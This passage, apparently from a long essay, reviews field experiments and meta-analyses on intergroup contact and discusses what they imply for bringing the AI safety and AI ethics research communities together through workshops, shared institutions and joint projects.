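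Contact had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations in experiments that isolated it, for instance by comparing players in mixed teams with players in teams from one group. An effect of that size would move the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. When contact was combined with something else, such as job training, and the comparison group got nothing, the average was 0.13. Lowe estimates that about three quarters of future programmes would have some positive effect, with most results between −0.2 and 0.35.

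### Programmes that met all four conditions

Half the programmes lasted an hour or less, but the longer ones did no better. The 14 in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions also did no better, so brief or badly arranged contact does not seem to explain the weak results. In-person programmes that met the conditions and were also long had an average effect of about 0.05.

Some studies of contact are rigorous tests. In Hungary, researchers randomly assigned seats in school classes, so more than 2,000 pupils spent several hundred hours beside a classmate who might be of another ethnicity or sex. They found no detectable effect on discrimination or friendships. In Norway, recruits shared rooms with ethnic minority soldiers during eight weeks of boot camp, with equal rank, joint tasks and officers in charge. Afterwards they had a better opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but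 were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live.

Allport's four conditions may still matter. Programmes that meet all four may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how bitter the conflict was to begin with, so comparing the two groups is a weak test. Experiments that vary one condition and hold the others steady are more informative, and Lowe finds that they tend to support Allport. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute task. In some pairs both partners' answers counted towards the reward, and in others only one's did. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only when both partners' answers counted. In a factory in West Bengal, Hindus who worked in teams with Muslims tended to develop better attitudes only on jobs that needed constant coordination. Those were also the jobs where mixing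 the teams lowered output.

The factory result suggests that the joint research projects most likely to improve attitudes may be the slow and irritating ones, where neither side can finish its part without the other. Giving each community its own chapter of a report is easier, but probably does less to improve how they see each other.

It is also somewhat unclear when a programme "meets" one of Allport's conditions. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, asked people online to read descriptions of 61 experiments and rate how far each met the conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100. No experiment scored above 90 on any condition, although all but eight of the papers claimed to satisfy at least one. Experiments with higher scores for common goals had smaller effects, the opposite of what Allport would predict. But the scores for common goals ran only from 43 to 86, so the comparison includes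 hardly any cases of groups working against each other and provides little evidence on whether a shared goal is better than a conflict.

### The people met and the rest of their group

Lowe's other main finding is that contact changes how people treat those they met more than how they treat the rest of the group. Within the same experiment, effects on the wider group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. Only about six experiments of each type measured both, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

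People can easily like one member of a group without changing their opinion of the group, by deciding that this person is an exception. Psychologists call this subtyping. An ethics researcher who enjoys working with a safety researcher may conclude that he is "one of the reasonable ones". That becomes harder to believe if she meets five more like him. Lowe and three colleagues tested this in India by having Hindus work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different one each day. Working with one partner produced more friendships and business ties. Only Hindus who worked with several changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and even they did not behave differently towards Muslims they hadn't met.

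It may also matter whether people remember which group their partner belongs to. Hewstone and Brown, who wanted groups to recognise each other's strengths, argued that a good experience with someone improves opinions of their group only if that person seems typical of it. On this view, if organisers left affiliations off the name badges to make a workshop friendlier, participants would make friends without changing their opinion of the other community. Other psychologists think that playing down the groups helps, because people get to know each other as individuals and the categories come to seem less useful. The field experiments have not settled this.

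Contact programmes can also aim to change attitudes across a whole community. In Nigeria, researchers and the aid organisation Mercy Corps set up joint committees of farmers and herders in ten communities and gave them money for projects such as boreholes. After 18 months, attitudes had improved compared with five communities without the programme, although most of the people surveyed had taken no part in it. The sample of fifteen communities was small, and the programme also included mediation and public forums. Still, the result suggests that a visible collaboration between well-known people in AI safety and AI ethics might influence colleagues who aren't involved.

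### Why Clochard's average is larger

Clochard, an economist at the University of Osaka, estimates the average effect of contact at 0.29 standard deviations, more than three times Lowe's figure for contact alone. The estimates differ this much even though the two economists published within two years of each other and drew on many of the same experiments.

About two thirds of the gap between Clochard's and Lowe's averages comes from which studies they included. Clochard pooled 209 outcomes from 61 papers, most of them not registered in advance. When he kept only the registered ones, his average fell to 0.15. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which results they counted. Clochard used all the main outcomes in each paper, while Lowe used only those the researchers had named beforehand. Clochard also combined experiments on contact alone with experiments that bundled contact with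 something else. Lowe applied his own method to 13 studies from an earlier version of Clochard's review and got an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12.

Online contact can't explain why Lowe's average is lower than Clochard's. Lowe included online experiments, unlike Clochard, but their effects were about 0.25 standard deviations larger than those of in-person experiments, which should have raised Lowe's average.

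Clochard also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it with two different methods gave estimates of 0.24 and 0.17. He and Lowe therefore agree that contact usually helps but disagree about how much. The lower estimates seem safer for AI researchers, because Clochard found smaller effects in more recent studies and among adults over 25, and because a funder deciding whether to pay for a workshop wants to know the average effect, including cases that would never have been published.

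### Football teams in Iraq

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Salma Mousa (2020) tested contact between groups with a much worse history than AI safety and AI ethics researchers have. In 2014 the Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues and told every team that it would receive three extra players, who might or might not be Christian. Randomly chosen teams got three Muslims, and the rest got three Christians.

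The leagues came close to Allport's ideal. Teammates had to cooperate to win, league rules gave the new players roughly equal time on the pitch, and local Christian leaders supported the project. All the Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State, so the Christians had no reason to suspect them of collaborating with it.

Mousa looked at what players did as well as what they said. The table shows the difference between Christians on mixed teams and those on all-Christian teams.

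| Behaviour | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Signing up for a mixed team next season | +13 percentage points |
| Voting for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Training with Muslims six months later | +49 points |
| Using a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |
| Attending a mixed social event | No detectable effect |

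The 49-point difference is large, but some of these players may simply have kept training with the teammates Mousa had assigned them. She points out that 15% of the mixed teams recruited more Muslim players, so inertia does not fully explain the difference. The sportsmanship vote is better evidence of a change in attitude, because players could not vote for anyone on their own team.

Off the pitch, players on mixed teams treated Muslim strangers much as before. They were no more comfortable than the other players with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslims for Christian suffering just as much. The study had only 42 teams, so Mousa could have missed a small effect. However, players on mixed teams became more likely to say that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, so some may have moved towards a common identity without changing their view of Muslims.

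The effects were strongest in teams that reached the final. Mousa had not planned this comparison, and teams that get on well may win more often. Still, the result is consistent with the 1977 experiment, in which success improved relations between groups that had worked together.

### Cricket leagues in India

The Iraqi experiment tested contact between teammates, but not between opponents. *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2020) tested both through cricket in rural India, where caste still largely decides who mixes with whom. Lowe randomly chose 800 of 1,261 young men to play in eight month-long leagues and used the rest as a comparison group. He put some players in teams from a single caste group and others in mixed teams. He also assigned opponents at random, so some men played mostly against other castes and others mostly against their own.

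Playing cricket alongside men of other castes led to more cross-caste friendships and less favouritism towards players' own caste. Men whose teammates all came from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players when they picked a team for a future match. An early version of the study, summarised in the AEA RCT Registry, reported a 33% fall in favouritism when players voted on who should receive cricket rewards. The men also did better in a trading exercise with real money, where they could earn more by dealing with people from other castes.

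Playing against other castes generally had the opposite effect. *Types of Contact* reports that it reduced interaction across castes and made trade less efficient, although Lowe's later review describes these harmful effects as imprecise. Taking part in a league still reduced the differences between castes overall, so the benefits of having teammates from other castes seem to have outweighed the harm of facing them as opponents.

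Lowe also paid some teams according to their joint results and others according to each man's own performance. The payment scheme made little difference, so some rivalry between teammates did not undo the effect of contact. This is encouraging for researchers, who also compete with their coauthors over the order of names on a paper.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Lowe recommended giving people goals "where they can succeed and fail together". The advice about failure needs some caution when groups have been rivals, because the former competitors in the 1977 experiment liked each other less after a joint failure. Events that bring the two AI communities together often put one person from each on a stage to debate, which makes them opponents in front of an audience from both sides. Asking the same two people to write something together would be closer to what worked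 in Lowe's study in India.

### When contact goes badly

For decades researchers mostly studied contact designed to be pleasant. In *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) looked at good and bad contact separately, using 238 samples with 152,985 people. Good contact went with less prejudice and bad contact with more, but the link was stronger for bad contact, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that bad contact statistically accounts for about 14% of the differences in prejudice, and good contact for about 5%.

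Much of this evidence can't show cause and effect, because prejudiced people may get into more quarrels or remember ordinary meetings as unpleasant. Paolini and colleagues offer a plausible reason why bad encounters would affect prejudice more than good ones. People come back after a good conversation and learn that the group's members vary, but they stay away after a bad one, so their last impression doesn't change. Consistent with this explanation, the gap between the effects of good and bad contact was wider where people could opt out.

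AI researchers can nearly always opt out of contact with the other group, whereas the schoolchildren in Hungary had to sit at the same desk again the next morning. In some of the stories that Bristow and colleagues collected, a safety researcher cross-examined an ethics researcher about rogue AI at a conference. After an encounter like that, the ethics researcher can avoid speaking to another safety researcher for years.

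People generally report more good encounters than bad ones, which may make up for the difference. In the 19 samples where people described encounters that were partly good and partly bad, contact was still associated with lower prejudice on average, about as strongly as good contact was. So an argument over dinner may do no harm if the rest of the dinner goes well.

Even well-run programmes sometimes backfire. Lowe describes classes for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers that reduced prejudice but made participants five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The researchers suspected that the teenagers wanted a break from each other.

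### Conversations between people who disagree

Most contact experiments involve groups that people are born into, such as Hindus and Muslims, who can play on the same team without discussing theology. AI safety and AI ethics researchers would usually meet to discuss the subject they disagree on, so political parties are a closer comparison.

In 2022 Erik Santoro and David Broockman published two experiments in which Democrats and Republicans who did not know each other talked by video. In the first, pairs who described their idea of a perfect day disliked the other party far less afterwards, but the effect wore off over time. The second experiment added conversations about disagreement, such as why each person supported their own party, and these had no effect on how people felt about the other party. People's views on democratic norms did not change much in either experiment, so even those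 who had warmed to the other party were not noticeably more committed to treating it fairly.

Given this result, organisers can have researchers talk about holidays, which may make them friendlier for a time without resolving their dispute, or about AI, which may not help. Talking about disagreements at least did no measurable harm.

In a more encouraging experiment, Erin Rossiter and Taylor Carlson had Americans chat online about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party, while people in a comparison group each worked alone on an essay about it. Three days later, those who had chatted were 0.36 standard deviations less hostile to the other party, according to Lowe. Political talk can therefore help, perhaps because discussing an event is easier than defending one's own side, or because typing is less stressful than facing an opponent on video.

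Six of the seven online experiments in Lowe's review dealt with political opponents, and online experiments had the largest effects. Contact may work unusually well between people who differ in opinion, or participants in online surveys may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. AI researchers would be especially good at guessing, because many of them read this kind of study.

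What people do in a conversation may matter more than who they talk to. In Florida, Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door for short conversations about transgender people, which included an exercise in taking another person's perspective. The conversations raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and later experiments found effects about half as large. Some of the canvassers were transgender. Lowe reanalysed the data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 standard deviations at the first follow-up but had no other detectable effect.

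Organisers could use this approach with the AI safety and AI ethics communities. People in both have stories about colleagues who mocked their concerns or made them fear for their jobs. A session in which each person tells such a story and hears one from the other side could reduce prejudice through empathy, and nobody would have to concede anything about the probability of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the effect would last through the next argument about that probability.

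### How many researchers an experiment would need

To test whether contact improves relations between the two communities, someone could invite half of a pool of researchers to joint workshops and later ask everyone in the pool how warmly they feel towards the other community. The number of people they need depends on how large an effect they expect.

Researchers usually test at the 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real effect of the expected size four times in five. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations, each of the two groups needs about

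*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Expected effect | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Paluck, Green and Green, all studies | 103 |
| 0.29 | Clochard, all studies | 187 |
| 0.15 | Clochard, registered studies only | 698 |
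| 0.10 | Lowe, rounded | 1,570 |
| 0.08 | Lowe, contact alone | 2,453 |

The experiment needs about 206 people if the effect size is 0.39, few enough for an organiser to find at one large conference, but 3,140 if it is 0.1. Nobody has a reliable count of active researchers in the two communities, but the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller built gives a rough idea. The larger experiment would have to enrol 69% of the network's 4,564 authors. About half of them had published on both sides, which leaves some 2,240 who had published on only one, fewer than the experiment needs. The network misses people who write only preprints and blog posts, so the real pool is larger, but busy researchers don't volunteer at anything close to a 69% rate.

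Better design can reduce the number. If the organisers also survey everyone beforehand, and the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, they need only about half as many people, or 800 per group. But people at the same workshop influence each other, so their answers are not fully independent. With 20 people in each workshop and a modest correlation of 0.05 between the answers of people who attended together, the required number nearly doubles again, to about 1,560. (Both correlations are invented, though neither is unusual.)

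The organisers could also test something easier to detect, which is whether workshops improve how participants feel about the people they met from the other community. If contact mostly changes those feelings, the effect size might be around 0.25, and an experiment with about 250 people per group could detect it. That experiment would not show whether the communities as a whole think any better of each other.

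A smaller experiment on the communities as a whole could easily mislead. If the true effect were 0.1 and the organisers recruited 100 people per group, they would have only about an 11% chance of a statistically significant result. A difference in favour of contact would have to reach 0.28 to be significant, so any success they reported would be at least 2.8 times the true effect. They would most likely find no significant difference, but that wouldn't show that the workshops had failed.

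## Shared workplaces, conferences and institutions

Some AI safety and AI ethics researchers already work for the same companies, go to the same conferences or advise the same governments. These settings could bring people together for years instead of an afternoon, without anyone having to recruit thousands of volunteers. Two studies of scientists give some idea of what to expect, because in both, somebody other than the scientists decided who would meet whom.

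### Ninety minutes in a room at Harvard

In 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Good proposals were likely to need both people who understood scanners and people who understood patients, and the two groups often didn't know each other. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that the researchers and the school built into the application process. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, where the researchers had randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people.

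Each room had a poster about every participant's idea. Half the people stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants from all three evenings, so they had the same written information about everybody but had spent time with only some of them.

Of the pairs who came on the same evening, 0.16% of those in different rooms later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of those who shared a room, an increase of 75%. The counts are small. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, when about eleven would have done so anyway. The result is significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the statistical model.

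Boudreau and colleagues report that the effect was especially strong for people in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology. A rough calculation from their published percentages suggests that it occurred only among people in the same area.

| Pairs who applied together | Shared a room | Different rooms, same evening |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 824 (1.33%) | 9 of about 2,375 (0.38%) |
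| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,878 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,587 (0.14%) |

Eleven pairs are too few to be sure, but a difference in training seems to have mattered much less than a difference in subject. By the same kind of calculation, sharing a room raised the rate from 0.16% to 0.27% for pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician, which is close to the overall effect.

If AI researchers behave similarly, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who both study how to teach a system what people want might start a project after a short meeting, despite their different training, while two people who have only "responsible AI" in common probably wouldn't. This favours Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's proposal to start from shared problems and leave the communities as they are.

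Merely attending on the same evening had no significant effect on who applied together, although everyone in the building could mingle over refreshments for 15 minutes. This suggests that coffee breaks at conferences may do little to start collaborations.

### Laboratories that had to move because of asbestos

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied much longer contact. From 1997, a public body spent 17 years removing asbestos from the Jussieu university campus in Paris, moving laboratories around the campus as it worked. The laboratories often had to move at short notice and had little say in where they went. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated another 248.

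Scientists normally have some choice of neighbours, which makes it hard to tell whether being close causes them to collaborate. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to work together as other pairs, but some had presumably wanted to be close because they already planned to collaborate. Because the asbestos forced laboratories to move, it largely removes this problem. Catalini compared pairs before and after they became neighbours and found that sharing a building made joint research 3.5 times as likely. Even so, only 0.4% of all pairs published together in any given year.

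Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, for instance because they worked on different topics. This looks like the opposite of the Harvard result, but both could be right. In ninety minutes people may only have time to find somebody who works on their own problem, whereas neighbours have years to discover less obvious connections. The papers that came out of these less obvious connections were also more likely to be highly cited. The papers that new neighbours wrote separately became more alike too, covering more of the same topics and citing more of the same literature.

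Moving laboratories apart had no significant effect on whether they worked together, though their other research became less similar. Scientists who already know each other can apparently keep collaborating from a distance, so a two-year fellowship in the other community's department could have effects that last well after it ends.

While the moves were going on, laboratories worked more with their neighbours, but their work with the rest of the campus fell by a larger amount. An AI ethics researcher who spends a year among safety researchers likewise has less time for her own field, and her colleagues there may notice her absence.

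Neither study measured what the scientists thought of each other, and nothing suggests that the imaging specialists despised the clinicians. They were kept apart by what economists call search costs, the time and trouble it takes to find a suitable partner. Many AI researchers probably have the same problem, and putting them in a room with suitable partners would help. But someone who regards AI safety as a pseudo-religion already knows where to find the people who work on it. If a shared institute produced many joint papers, they might all come from strangers who had never held a grudge, while the people who did hold one went on as before.

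### Opponents who design one test together

Adversarial collaboration is meant for researchers who know each other's work and reject it. The opponents agree in advance on a study that could show who is right, run it together, and publish whatever they find, often with a neutral arbiter to settle disputes. In principle, this meets all of Allport's conditions. Both sides have an equal say in the design and want an answer, each needs the other's help to produce a test they both accept, and the arbiter or a funder backs the arrangement.

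Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, one of which was about Tajfel's minimal group effect. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. When asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none, and any conflict they did report tended to be minor. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, and most thought the result was better. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of them would be selective about the partner or the question. One had also taken part in the usual exchange of an article, a critical comment and a reply, and found it much more confrontational.

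They were less successful at changing their minds. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. One said that people don't seem to change their minds much, but do become a little more open-minded.

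These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, and people who volunteer to work with an opponent may be unusually easy to work with. The arbiters also did a lot to prevent conflict, and sometimes put the two sides on separate email threads. Isch and colleagues had no measure of how the opponents felt about each other beforehand, so they can't say whether anyone became less hostile. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, which recommends the method, claims only that it "might reduce interpersonal conflict".

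Even when rival researchers work together peacefully, the conflict in their wider field may continue. In 2023 the Cogitate Consortium published the first results of a joint test of two rival theories of consciousness. According to *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, integrated information theory did not win, but its competitor did worse. A few months later, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a decade-long debate, and that longer programmes need a funder as well as opponents who are willing to take part.

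In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group were experts on AI, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute reports that the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that if people disagreed only because they hadn't heard the other side's case, so much exposure to it would have moved them further. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a later article from the same institute, describes itself in its subtitle as exploring the "limits" of the method.

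The sceptics were not AI ethics researchers, so the project provides no evidence about relations between the two communities. It also dealt with forecasts about 2100, which nobody can check for decades. The communities would do better to start with a question they can answer within a year. For instance, they could test whether training a model to be less biased makes its safeguards against dangerous requests easier to get around. Each side would write down its prediction first, and each would need the other's expertise to run the test properly.

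### Hosts, guests and equal status

An adversarial collaboration can be designed to meet Allport's conditions, but companies, conferences and public bodies exist for other reasons, and whoever runs them decides what people there work on.

AI companies employ people from both communities. Kasirzadeh, for example, has posts at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University. Executives set the priorities, usually with the next product in mind. Two researchers may have the same job title and salary, but the one whose team gets more computing power or can delay a launch has more status in practice. Whether the two communities have equal status can therefore differ between companies and even between teams.

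At FAccT and AIES, the ethics community's two main conferences, equal status depends more on how people treat each other. Safety researchers can submit papers and attend, but they are visitors to a community with its own customs. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* contains anecdotes about visitors whose blunt questions about rogue AI felt like interrogation.

These stories are second-hand, and it is unclear how often this happened, but they are easy to believe. A researcher presenting work on biased hiring software at her own conference doesn't expect to have to justify her views on another field's subject to a stranger. The questioner risked nothing, since nobody was asking him why researchers in his own field said so little about hiring. An organiser could fix this fairly easily by having each person ask one question and answer one.

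People made more careful attempts in 2023, holding informal dialogue sessions alongside FAccT and the workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley. Meeting at both events has the advantage that each community gets to host.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is supposed to belong to both the safety and ethics communities. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and its president is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist best known in this debate for his work on safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count its launch among the signs that bridging has begun. However, a shared name doesn't ensure that both sides feel welcome, and a president from one side could make the other doubt that the association is equally theirs. The people who submit papers to it have also already accepted that safety and ethics go together,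 so it may mostly attract those who least need contact with the other side.

The balance of papers would be fairly easy to check. Roytburg and Miller published their study of the divide in the association's 2026 proceedings. Researchers could apply their keyword method to the rest of the volume and count how many authors had previously published only on safety or only on ethics.

Governments decide who takes part in the public bodies. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, so the safety community's term defined the subject from the start. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which uses the same term in its title. More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory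 panel. An ethics researcher can have real influence in a body like this, but she joins as an expert on one part of a subject defined as safety.

### What people have to produce together

Everyone at an AI company has some interest in a successful release, and most people on safety and ethics teams want to prevent a harmful one. But these teams also compete for the same few weeks of testing before the launch. Many companies publish a system card with each major model, which can report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous abilities. The card is in a sense a joint product, but if each team runs its own tests and writes its own pages, nobody has to understand the others' work. Field experiments on contact suggest that this division of labour does little to improve the teams' attitudes toward each other.

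A company could give its safety and ethics teams a problem that neither can solve alone. Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions also blocks harmless ones, and does so more often for people who write in certain dialects. The safety team knows what a weaker filter would let through, and the ethics team knows how to find out whose harmless questions the stronger one blocks. The teams would probably argue several times, but they would have to agree on one setting before the release.

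Conferences require much less interaction. People arrive with finished papers, usually written with colleagues from their own community, and can leave without speaking to anyone from the other. In 2024, AIES accepted an extended abstract by Bristow and colleagues on the divide itself, so the subject is not taboo there, but accepting it doesn't get members of the two communities to write papers together.

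Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a pattern they call compartmentalised coexistence, in which the two communities hold separate panels, or share one where they state their priorities and avoid the hard questions. They see some use in this, because it lets people form a broad coalition and show regulators a united front without first resolving their differences. But it also lets each field go on reinventing the other's ideas without citing them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer joint red-teaming, in which people from both fields attack an AI system to find its faults, and evaluations that both fields design together.

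The Harvard experiment suggests how a conference could encourage this. Its organisers offered grants that only attendees could apply for. A funder could do the same at FAccT or IASEAI, with rooms arranged by problem instead of by field. The funder would need to require at least one applicant from each community on each application, because people tend to apply with existing colleagues. At Harvard, 148 of the 224 applications included only one attendee.

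The public institutes require their staff to produce joint work, such as tests of new models. Whether those tests bring the safety and ethics communities together depends on what governments ask for. If governments want to know only whether a model can help with weapons and cyberattacks, an expert on discrimination has little to do.

Of these settings, the International AI Safety Report comes closest to requiring people to agree on a text. Its first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias and loss of control under the same heading, as two kinds of AI malfunction. This put each community's main concern in the same chapter, and contributors had to word the discussion of loss of control so that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept it. The 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most advanced systems, and it kept a section on loss of control but dropped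 the one on bias. The experts were still producing a report together, but the ethics community had less reason to see it as their own.

### Support that managers and ministers can withdraw

Allport's fourth condition, support from those in charge, has been unreliable in AI.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Late that year managers asked her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google could not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. Thousands of people, many of them Google employees, signed a letter supporting her.

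Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files. The paper appeared at FAccT the next month, and the conference suspended Google's sponsorship. By then the ethics community had good reason to doubt that a company would protect researchers who criticised its products.

Safety researchers had a similar experience at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI divided the remaining members among its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

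These cases show how weak the fourth condition is at an AI company, but they are not evidence that contact fails, because neither company had set up its team to bring safety and ethics researchers together. People who may not have a team next year have little reason to spend months learning to work with another one, and if they expect cuts, they may see that other team as a rival for the remaining resources.

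The two cases could also give the communities a shared experience to discuss, since researchers on both sides have had an employer withdraw support from work it once advertised. The end of the superalignment team is some evidence against the ethics side's suspicion that companies prefer the safety community, because OpenAI gave up the team when its work needed resources that the company wanted for other things.

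Governments have also changed their institutes' priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work towards the safety community's concerns, or at least those that overlap with national security. Changes at the American institute disappointed both sides. In March 2025 new instructions for its outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and in June the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither half of a joint safety and ethics project begun there the year before would still have been in favour.

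Institutions also matter because so few people connect the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their co-authorship network, the share of links that stayed within one community rose from 83.1% to 89.7%. If those authors lose their jobs or tire of the work, much of the connection between the fields could be lost. Partnerships in the Paris laboratories survived being split up, which gives some hope. Gebru and Mitchell also kept working together, writing their reply to the pause letter two years after both had left Google. But partnerships need time to form before they can survive a separation.

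The table below compares these settings, with adversarial collaboration as a benchmark. A question mark means the answer is unknown until somebody surveys the people involved.

| Setting | Equal status | Common goal | Must they produce something together? | Support from those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies with both kinds of team | ? Probably varies with budgets and power over launches | Partly: a release that does no harm, but teams compete for time and computing power | Sometimes, though often in separate parts | Unreliable, as at Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024 |
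| FAccT and AIES | Ethics researchers are the hosts | Weak: most people come to present their own work | No | Some: AIES has published work on the divide |
| IASEAI | ? Equal in name | Yes, as stated in its name | Not to attend or submit a paper | Yes, it exists for this purpose |
| UK and US institutes | ? The safety community's terms came first | Set by government, and narrower in Britain since 2025 | Yes for staff, within the remit | Changes with the government |
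| International AI Safety Report 2026 | ? Formally all are experts, under a chair from the safety side | One assessment of the evidence, without a separate section on bias | Yes, a common text | Yes, from over 30 countries and international organisations |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, if both control the design | Yes, an answer both will accept | Yes | Depends on an arbiter and a patient funder |

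## Unequal power between the two communities

Allport wanted groups to have equal status because he expected contact to do little good without it. A more troubling possibility is that contact between unequal groups improves relations but harms the weaker group, because its members come to like the stronger group, stop noticing how much more it has, and ask for less. Hässler, Uluğ and colleagues (2020), in *Intergroup Contact and Social Change*, quote the social psychologist Stephen Reicher, who wrote in 2012 that "contact might make for a more civil society, but it maintains an unequal society".

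Many in the ethics community believe that the safety community has more money and influence. If they are right, they have reason to be wary of joint workshops and statements of common ground, even when the invitation is friendly.

### Who got the course credits

In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) created a small inequality in the laboratory by assigning students to a stronger or a weaker group and putting the stronger one in charge of handing out course credits at the end. Before that, they had members of the two groups meet and told some to discuss what the groups had in common and others to discuss how they differed.

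After talking about common ground, members of the weaker group thought better of the stronger group, paid less attention to the inequality and expected a fairer share of the credits. But the stronger group discriminated against them whatever the two groups had discussed, according to *The Irony of Harmony*, a summary from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. Students in the stronger group had also come to like those in the weaker group more after talking about common ground, according to *Discussing Differences between Groups* (Vezzali, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2017), but they were no more generous.

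Talking about common ground did not make the stronger group less fair, so the harm lies in the weaker group's expectation of fair treatment. Even that expectation probably did not hurt them in the experiment, because they had no obvious way to press for more credits. Outside the laboratory, people who expect fair treatment may not protest or negotiate, and they can lose out as a result.

Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. The survey can't show that friendship caused this, since Arabs who were less interested in change may have found it easier to make Jewish friends.

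A shared label may have a similar effect. Vezzali and colleagues describe an experiment by Banfield and Dovidio (2013) in which white Americans read about a black candidate who did not get a job. When the discrimination was subtle, participants reminded of a common American identity saw less bias and were less willing to protest. When it was blatant, the reminder made no significant difference. In another of Banfield and Dovidio's experiments, people reminded of both racial and national identities were more willing to protest than people reminded only of the national one. This is another reason to prefer umbrella labels that include both communities' names.

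### What 98 studies found

*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) pooled 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. People who had more contact with the advantaged group saw slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07). They were slightly less inclined to take collective action, such as protesting or signing petitions (−0.06), and gave slightly less support to reparative policies such as affirmative action (−0.07).

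These correlations are very small. If contact and perceived injustice both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.07 means that about 48% of people with above-average contact see more injustice than average, compared with 52% of people with below-average contact. The results also varied widely. Depending on the outcome, 25% to 36% of studies found that people with more contact supported change more, not less, perhaps because spending time with a better-off group sometimes shows people how much better off it is.

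The correlation with perceived injustice was stronger, at −0.13, in studies of adults who had direct and pleasant contact. Workshop organisers try to arrange this kind of contact, so they can't dismiss the objection just because the overall average is small.

But nearly all the studies measured everything at one time, and people who demand change may avoid the other group. Bad encounters may also make people demand change, while good ones do nothing. People who have more good encounters tend to have fewer bad ones, so good contact could appear to weaken demands for change even if it had no effect. Some studies measured both kinds of contact, which let Reimer and Sengupta estimate the correlation for each while holding the other constant.

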